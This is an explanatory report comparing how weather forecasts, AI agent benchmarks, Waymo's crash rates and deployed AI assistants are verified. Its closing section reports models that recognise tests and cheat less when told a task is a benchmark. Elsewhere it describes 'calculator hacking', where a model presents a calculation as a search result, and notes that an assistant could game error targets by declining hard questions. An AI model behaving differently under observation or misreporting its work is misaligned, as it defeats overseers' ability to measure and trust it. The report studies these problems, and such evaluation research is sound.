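1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task it always or never solves, and 0 on a task it solves half the time. The final score is the average over all tasks.

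Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on a set of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and never the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A benchmark that reports only average success gives these agents the same score. If failures are easy to spot, as when a program doesn't run, Agent B is more useful because its user can try again. If nobody checks the work, Agent A is safer because its user can learn which two tasks not to give it.

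The measure gives a perfect 1 to an agent that fails every task every time, much as Doolittle's measure of 1884 gave a perfect score to a forecaster who was always wrong. An agent's score also depends partly on its accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of 80% cannot score below 0.36, and one with 95% cannot score below 0.81.

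Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. With *K* independent runs, chance adds an average of 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the score for a task. Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying the score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 corrects for this. Sampling error inflates the reliability term of the Brier score in the same way.

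Four readers spotted an error in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, and the published version corrects it. They could find the error because the formula was public, just as Gilbert could correct Finley because Finley had published his counts.

### What the repeated runs found

Over 24 months of releases, the agents' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well confidence predicts success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The results for the separate measures were uneven:

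- **Consistency:** Scores were low for all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- **Robustness:** Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.
- **Calibration:** Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, Claude models in particular.
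- **Discrimination:** This is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. It generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- **Safety:** Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Like the forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning, the newer agents on GAIA report confidence that is of little help to a user deciding which results to check.

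For the overall score, Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, without comparing it to a baseline. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always says "90%" would score 0.91, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and always says "60%" would score 0.76. Neither agent's forecasts distinguish its successes from its failures, so a meteorologist would give both a skill of zero. Part of any rise in this measure may therefore just reflect a rise in accuracy. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

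Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the study used only the other 26. The agents looked much better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set. An agent that solves a task, says it is confident and is then marked wrong by a faulty answer key looks overconfident. Weather services have the same problem with faulty observations, although few rain gauges are wrong on half of all days.

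With only 26 tasks, the airline results are imprecise. If an agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 80%, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, and more runs of the same tasks wouldn't reduce it. The study also used a single software setup for each benchmark, and another might give different results. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The finding that consistency lags behind accuracy is probably sound for the models tested, but it is weak evidence about models released since.

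### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are the closest equivalent to weather verification for language models. People and models can answer the same questions, and they submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so there is no answer key to leak. The forecasts are then judged against what happened, which leaves much less room for argument about who was right.

Early results were poor. A comment under the LessWrong post *are language models good at making predictions* quotes a study in which GPT-4's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for human forecasters. In today's form of the score, forecasting 50% every time would give 0.25. The post's own test used questions that had already been settled, and another commenter asked whether GPT-4 might have known some of the outcomes. Testing AI weather models on past years raises the same doubt, which live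 contests remove because the outcomes are not yet known.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do. Even a good contest result would be weak evidence about a chatbot's everyday answers, because contest questions are far more precise than most of what people type into a chat window. For example, a system that gives a sensible 35% chance of a change in interest rates may still state as certain a tax rule that doesn't exist.

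### Test questions and live use

Apart from the contests, nearly all these figures come from questions chosen for a test. Samples of real use are rarer. One is OpenAI's chart of errors in ChatGPT traffic from August 2025. AINews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* reports another, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of anonymised ChatGPT queries. This relative figure helps in choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show how often either makes errors. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

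Reports of AI failures are usually not enough to calculate how often a system fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that these reports seldom include how much the system was used. For example, an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case became well known, but it could have been one wrong answer in ten or one in a hundred thousand. Pan and colleagues therefore use such incidents to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

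Developers revise system cards after release, but mainly to correct or clarify them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9, and two days later the company corrected some mislabelled figures, a description of a result and spelling errors. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publication to explain, among other things, which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. That detail matters for the same reason that forecasters verify against new weather. Neither revision added a new measurement of how the model performs in use.

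Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an AI system goes out of date when its model, sources or tools change, and new models replace old ones quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, twelve weeks after the card for Fable 5. A popular chatbot answers so many questions in twelve weeks that even a small random sample, properly checked, would give a precise error rate before the next model arrived, whereas twelve weeks of hurricane forecasts would be far too few to judge a forecaster by.

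## Self-driving cars: crash rates against human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a record on its website much like a weather service's. It defines each type of crash, counts the miles driven and compares its cars' crashes with a baseline of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal government.

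### The duty to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order requires named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. A *Level 2* system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must pay attention at all times. An *automated driving system*, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

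The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. These are the deadlines, counted from when the company learns of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
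| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

An allegation of a crash is enough to trigger the duty to report, so a company can't wait for confirmation. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

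The 2025 version reduced reporting. It added the $1,000 threshold, which mainly removes cases where another vehicle bumps into a stationary robotaxi. It also dropped some Level 2 crashes. Hawkins, in *Trump updates Biden's robo-car crash reporting rule to benefit Tesla*, described this as a gain for the company with the most Level 2 cars on the road. Companies also no longer have to file a report for months without crashes. This saves paperwork, but if a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for missing cases.

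In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. Some commenters had asked it to collect mileage and have the reports independently verified. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects both requests, explaining that the order is an early warning of safety defects and isn't meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so mileage may come up again. The government is also developing new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

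Without mileage, the federal reports can't show which cars are safer. Suppose one company reports 200 crashes and another reports 50. If the first drove 100 million miles and the second drove 10 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 5, so the first would be much safer despite reporting four times as many crashes.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo supplies the missing mileage itself, on its Safety Impact hub. These are its results up to June 2026 for all five of its listed areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), in crashes per million miles:

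| | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the last column are approximate. They are based on the Waymo crash counts implied by the published figures, about 183, 80 and 3, and on the assumption that the human rates are exact. They therefore cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, not uncertainty in the human rates, which most of the disputes are about.

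The reduction in the crash rate is the skill score used for weather forecasts, with crashes in place of errors. For injury crashes, the skill is

(3.77 − 0.67) / 3.77 = 0.82.

As in weather forecasting, the score depends heavily on the baseline. Waymo's injury rate is higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Its skill is also higher there, 90% against 71%, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile. Mistakenly using Phoenix drivers as the baseline for the San Francisco cars would lower the cars' skill from 90% to 66%.

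Waymo updates the hub roughly three months after each reporting period ends. In December 2025, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covered the figures through that September, and in late September 2026, Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) covered those through June. Anyone can download the miles driven in each city, the human benchmarks and a list of the crashes with their federal report numbers. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) explains changes in method and links to earlier versions of the data, so readers can check whether an improvement came from the cars or from a change in the calculation.

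### The studies behind the figures

The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and took the human rates from state records of mileage and police-reported crashes. The hub now applies the same methods to nearly five times as many miles. These are the most common types of injury crash, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

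| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures don't show who hit whom, but an outside study suggests that the other driver usually ran into the Waymo.

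That study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Companies must report robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. To make the robotaxi and human records comparable, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read the description in each federal report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met this standard. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo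 and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Chance variation in the 64 crashes alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

The result depends on the filtering. If 22% is also about the right share for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every report would have given Waymo roughly 5.8 crashes per million miles and made it look more dangerous than human drivers.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% on Waymo's hub. The two sources differ much more on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and the hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap is due to different definitions and periods, since the IIHS data end in December 2024. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. If the police in a city record few minor crashes,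 human drivers look safer than they are, while the researchers still count every Waymo crash that should have been reported. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

### Are human drivers a fair baseline?

Researchers can't compare robotaxis and human drivers on exactly the same trips, the way meteorologists can score two forecasters on the same days, so they have to adjust the human crash rate to match the roads the robotaxis drive on.

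Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If it has 2.4 crashes per million miles, its skill is 14% against the citywide rate and 50% against the adjusted one. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment for small areas within each city and publishes the data needed to repeat it.

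The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the state mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more late-night driving than people do, the human baseline is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

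A subtler mistake, which would make robotaxis look worse, is to use crashes per mile as the human benchmark instead of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo points out that the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi exactly as safe as the average driver would be in 3.3 crashes per million miles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make it seem over 70% more dangerous.

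The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA called that bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the safety of today's roads, so today's drivers are the right comparison. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

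The average driver is a good baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter baseline. The hurricane centre's critics had a similar complaint about CLIPER5 as a baseline. The closest thing to a stricter test is a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The comparison with recent models accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but not for that of sober drivers.

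### Crashes that nobody reported

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's skill would fall from 82% to 74%.

Leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even alleged injuries. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. Airbag deployments are better evidence against this objection, because Waymo applies no correction to them and still finds an 82% reduction. The complaint that Waymo's cars injure fewer people because they sometimes travel empty doesn't apply to this figure either, since the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

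Waymo's hub also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car allegedly contributed. Waymo excludes them because police databases don't count vehicles that weren't hit. That reason is sound, but it means the hub wouldn't count a collision between two cars avoiding a robotaxi that had stopped without warning. The hurricane centre's rules similarly leave out storms that are still forming. Waymo could publish a separate count of its no-contact crashes without changing its comparison.

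### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Suppose human drivers on the same roads were involved in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (an illustrative figure). Over 271 million miles, they would have about four. A fleet twice as safe would have about two, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have two or fewer about 23% of the time. With ten times as many miles, the expected numbers would be about 40 and 20, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

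Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes from Waymo's smaller sample. The gap between its mileage and the trillions of miles Americans drive each year therefore matters much less than critics sometimes suggest. Similarly, nearly all the uncertainty in assessing Finley's many forecasts came from the small number of tornadoes.

The smaller group is a problem for some of the figures on the hub. It shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The overall reduction of 95% is much better supported, although it rests on about three Waymo crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a crash "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived in time. Two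 more confirmed crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that people caused, and a robotaxi may kill someone through a mistake that no human driver would make.

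The hub pools data from all software versions since the service began, which makes its averages more precise, but older versions' good record over millions of miles could mask a bad new version for a while. Waymo says it tests each version before release and may analyse shorter periods as its mileage grows.

### A company that scores itself

Waymo chooses the methods, calculates the results and benefits when they are good. ForecastWatch's clients had a similar interest in the weather rankings they paid for, but outsiders can check far more of Waymo's work. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file by law, its methods have been peer reviewed, and IIHS reached a similar result for injuries using its own classification.

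The mileage is harder to check because NHTSA doesn't collect it, and Teoh and colleagues had to get theirs from Waymo. But an honest mistake is unlikely to change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 80% instead of 82%. Its injury crash rate would match human drivers' only if its cars had driven less than a fifth of the stated distance.

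The IIHS method may not work for much longer. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they ask for better national data on crashes and mileage. The method also depends on companies leaving the descriptions public. The federal order lets companies claim that all or part of a description is confidential, and researchers can't classify a crash if its description is withheld.

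### Why Tesla and other operators publish less

The IIHS study used 1,692 federal records of crashes involving highly automated vehicles, but calculated a rate only for Waymo. Waymo's hub quotes David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, as hoping that other companies will "follow suit" in sharing detailed crash and mileage data.

Tesla has long published the average distance its customers' cars travel between crashes with driver assistance switched on, next to an average for US traffic. These figures are much less informative than Waymo's. A national average is a poor baseline for cars driven on particular roads, since human injury rates vary more than threefold even among Waymo's five areas. With a Level 2 system, the driver is also supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so a low crash rate is partly due to the driver.

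This is partly because the companies run different businesses. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it knows where every car has been and can inspect it after a crash. A carmaker whose customers drive all over the country would find it harder to match their trips to local crash rates, but if it can count their miles, it could probably publish them by region and type of road.

Small operators have a better excuse, because they have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. Human drivers would average about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over one million miles. A small company that drove that far without such a crash would have proved almost nothing about its safety, and one with a single crash would appear five times as dangerous as human drivers.

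Incentives probably matter more. Waymo needs cities and passengers to trust cars with no driver, and it has good results to show them. A company with worse results would have less reason to publish, but a failure to publish doesn't show that a company's results are bad. NHTSA could find out by requiring every operator to report its miles along with its crashes. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the crash reports. Reporting a monthly mileage total for each city would add little work for a company that runs its own fleet.

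## Which verification practices carry over to deployed AI

Weather forecasters have several advantages unrelated to their skill. The outcome is known within days, and people who had no part in the forecast can observe it. Before then, the forecast is on file and the weather service has defined the event. The forecast also doesn't change the weather. A hurricane forecast may save lives by persuading people to evacuate, which would make it hard to score by the number of deaths, but the storm follows the same path whether or not anyone leaves.

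An AI company can easily have its answers on file, because its servers can store them. How far the other conditions hold depends on what people use the system for:

| | When the outcome arrives | Who can observe it | What counts as correct | Can the answer change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | Within days | Anyone with a rain gauge | An amount fixed beforehand | No |
| Delivery time | Within hours or days | Courier and customer | Arrival within a stated margin | Slightly, if drivers hurry to meet it |
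| Computer code | Minutes for tests, months for hidden faults | Anyone who can run it | Passing the tests | No |
| Factual answer | When somebody looks it up | Anyone with a good source | Agreement with the source | Rarely |
| Personal advice | Years later, if ever | Mostly the user | No agreed answer | Yes |

Delivery times are almost as easy to verify as rain, but code is a little harder. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal checks, which are decisive within a fixed system of rules, from empirical checks, which rely on observation. A proof checker is formal, but the paper classes software tests as empirical because they try a program in only some of the situations it will meet. Code that passes every test in June may still fail on 29 February. A developer could therefore publish both the share of code that passes its tests and the share that needs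 repair within, say, 90 days.

Checking factual answers requires *graders*, people or AI systems that compare each answer with a trusted source. This works well for tax rules, where official guidance exists, but less well for disputed history.

Advice is the hardest output to verify. If an assistant advises someone to turn down a job and the person does so, nobody will find out how the job would have gone. A single accuracy figure for advice would mean very little, but a grader can still check the facts in the advice and whether the assistant followed a stated rule, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

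### Archived answers and random samples

Archiving is probably the easiest practice to transfer. Each record should include the answer, the time, the model version and the instructions the model was running under. An archive that only the company controls is weaker evidence than a public weather forecast, which thousands of people saw at the time. The company could fix this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, so an auditor could detect later changes without the public seeing any conversations.

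The company then needs a random sample, in which every answer has a known chance of being selected, whether or not anyone complained about it. Even medical device makers rarely plan to collect this kind of evidence. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9% of the documents included a prospective study of the device after its release.

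OpenAI has come closest to forecast verification with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages to a model already in use, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use AI graders with fixed instructions to count each kind of misbehaviour. The results are forecasts of how often it will happen after release.
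4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. Across several releases, the paper reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

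The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and they expect to reduce those differences. Until they do, a low forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence that it will be rare.

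### Baselines and comparisons between versions

Williams and colleagues also tested the AI equivalent of a persistence forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Persistence is hard to beat when little changes. The researchers deserve credit for registering this comparison beforehand and reporting the result.

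They emphasise that the simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is unfair to persistence because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every such category. Researchers who test weather models only on days of record heat have a similar problem.

A company that publishes its AI assistant's error rate every month needs a fixed baseline, like CLIPER5 for hurricane tracks. An AI model with downloadable weights could serve as the baseline if the company ran it on each month's sample. In a month of hard questions, its errors would rise along with the assistant's. However, an old model's training data doesn't cover recent events, so the assistant's skill relative to the baseline would seem to grow even if the assistant never improved. The company could leave questions about recent events out of the skill calculation,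 or replace the baseline every few years and run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

Comparing performance on the same cases, known as homogeneous comparison, is easier for AI than for human weather forecasters. Testers can give a new model last month's questions, but they can't fairly test a forecaster on last month's storms, because the forecaster remembers them. The choice of questions still matters. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use and from human attempts to provoke failures. Such a comparison can mislead if the testers choose requests that the older model handled badly.

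Suppose a model mishandles a certain type of request 20% of the time, at random. If testers collect 100 requests that it mishandled and run the same model on them again, it will mishandle only about 20. A new version identical to the old one would therefore appear to have eliminated 80% of the failures. Random samples of live use don't have this problem.

Replaying old conversations is harder when an agent uses tools, because the websites and files it accessed may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code, and past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

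### Stated confidence, types of use and targets

A reliability diagram requires a probability for every answer. An agent can state the chance that its code will pass its tests, but chatbots mostly express confidence in words. An AI company could group archived answers by whether they were worded as "certain", "probably" or "not sure", as the hurricane centre did with the wording of its old outlooks, and calculate the percentage of each group that was right. If the "certain" answers were right 94% of the time and the "probably" answers 95%, users would learn that "certain" answers were no more reliable than "probably" ones.

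Results by type of use matter because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, and an average over all tasks can hide the difference. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI made consultants more productive on many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't.

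However, each type needs enough cases. A sample of 2,000 split evenly among 20 types leaves 100 answers for each, and six errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 12%. For a rare but important type, such as drug doses, the company could grade 500 extra answers and give them less weight in the total.

AI companies could easily adopt the practice of publishing targets, but targets are also easy to game. An assistant could meet a target of 5% errors by declining hard questions, so the company should also publish the share of questions the assistant declined. The company would also have to admit when it missed a target, as the hurricane centre did when it missed both of its targets in 2025.

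Konrad and colleagues also want operators to decide in advance which results would make them restrict or withdraw a system. Weather services have no real equivalent, because withdrawing hurricane forecasts would not make anyone safer.

### Open data and a common scorer

AI companies can't publish their raw data as the hurricane centre does, because users' conversations are private. They could instead publish counts of right and wrong answers for each version, type of use and level of confidence. Outsiders could calculate most of the scores from these counts, though they would have to trust that the answers were graded correctly.

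Outsiders can also use public conversations. WildChat contains anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by volunteers who received free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to make a rough estimate of how common a problem is, but it is a poor basis for ranking models.

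A common scorer would apply the same definitions and graders to every company. Without one, two error rates of 6% may not be comparable, because one company's users may ask mostly about cooking and the other's about law. Outsiders could find The Weather Channel's wet bias without the company's help, but nobody outside an AI company can see the answers it gives to other people. The scorer would therefore need access to private samples of those answers.

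### An invented monthly report

Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions in a month. The company draws 2,000 of the answers at random, has them graded, and runs a fixed baseline model on the same questions:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 of 2,000 (6%, ±1 point) |
| Baseline's wrong answers | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Skill | (10 − 6) / 10 = 40% |
| Answers that caused serious harm | 0 |

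The standard error of the 6% is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000), or about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 7%. The range would be almost the same if the assistant had answered 100 million questions, because it depends on the size of the sample. For the whole month, this range implies between 500,000 and 700,000 wrong answers.

Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 2,000 questions, both models were wrong on 80, the assistant alone on 40 and the baseline alone on 120. The standard error of the 4-point difference is then about 0.6 points. With separate samples of 2,000 questions each, it would be about 0.9.

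The assistant also stated its confidence in each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,700 | 1,649 | 97% | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 200 | 168 | 84% | 2.6 points |
| 60% | 100 | 63 | 63% | 4.8 points |

Of the 200 answers stated at 90%, 32 were wrong, when good calibration would have produced about 20. The gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is decent evidence of overconfidence. Of the answers stated at 99%, 51 were wrong instead of the expected 17, and users are probably least likely to check these answers. This group still looks better on a diagram because its point is only 2 percentage points below the diagonal.

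The sample of 2,000 answers contained no serious harm, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.15%, or 15,000 cases a month. At that rate, a random sample of this size would still contain no cases about 5% of the time (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower the upper limit to 100 cases a month, the company would have to grade about 300,000 answers and find no serious harm in any of them. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 50 times a month for this assistant.

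*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular failure, then extrapolates from the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict what will happen with many more. The predictions worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. At that ratio, a test of 2,000 questions would support predictions for 2 million, a fifth of the month's use. The method also requires somebody to have thought of the failure beforehand.

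### Grading errors, changing questions and private conversations

The ±1 point in the invented report covers only the luck of the sample. Graders also make mistakes. Suppose the true error rate is 6%, but the grader misses a tenth of the wrong answers and marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong. The measured rate will be

0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 7.3%

If a new version halves the true rate to 3%, the measured rate falls to 4.6%, so a 50% improvement looks like 36%. The company can correct for this if people recheck a random sample of the grader's work and estimate how often it makes both kinds of mistake. Mistakes that the grader shares with the assistant are harder to correct for. An AI grader built from a similar model may accept a false fact that the assistant stated, just as a hurricane forecast and the best track can share an error from the same satellite.

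The mix of questions also changes. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of cooking questions and 12% of tax questions wrong. When 10% of the questions are about tax, its overall error rate is 3%. If the share of tax questions rises to 30% before the filing deadline, the overall rate rises to 5%, although the assistant is as good as before. Separate error rates for each type of question, or an overall rate calculated with a constant mix, would show that the change in the mix caused the increase.

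Models change often, and a version's name may not identify what users got. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, may have caused some of this variation. A rate measured in a model's first week could therefore be a poor guide to its third month, which is a good argument for reporting rates monthly instead of only at release.

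Privacy limits which conversations a company can sample. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through the interface that other companies build products on. A hospital that uses one of those products would learn little from the results, but it could grade a random sample of its own conversations and share only the counts.

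### Models that notice a test

The atmosphere behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Models are good at recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before their release. In one test described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of the runs.

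A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so these percentages don't show how far the results are wrong. There is some evidence that behaviour does change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results "very tentative", and they come from only one task.

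Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to what one might expect. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Some agents may have failed because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

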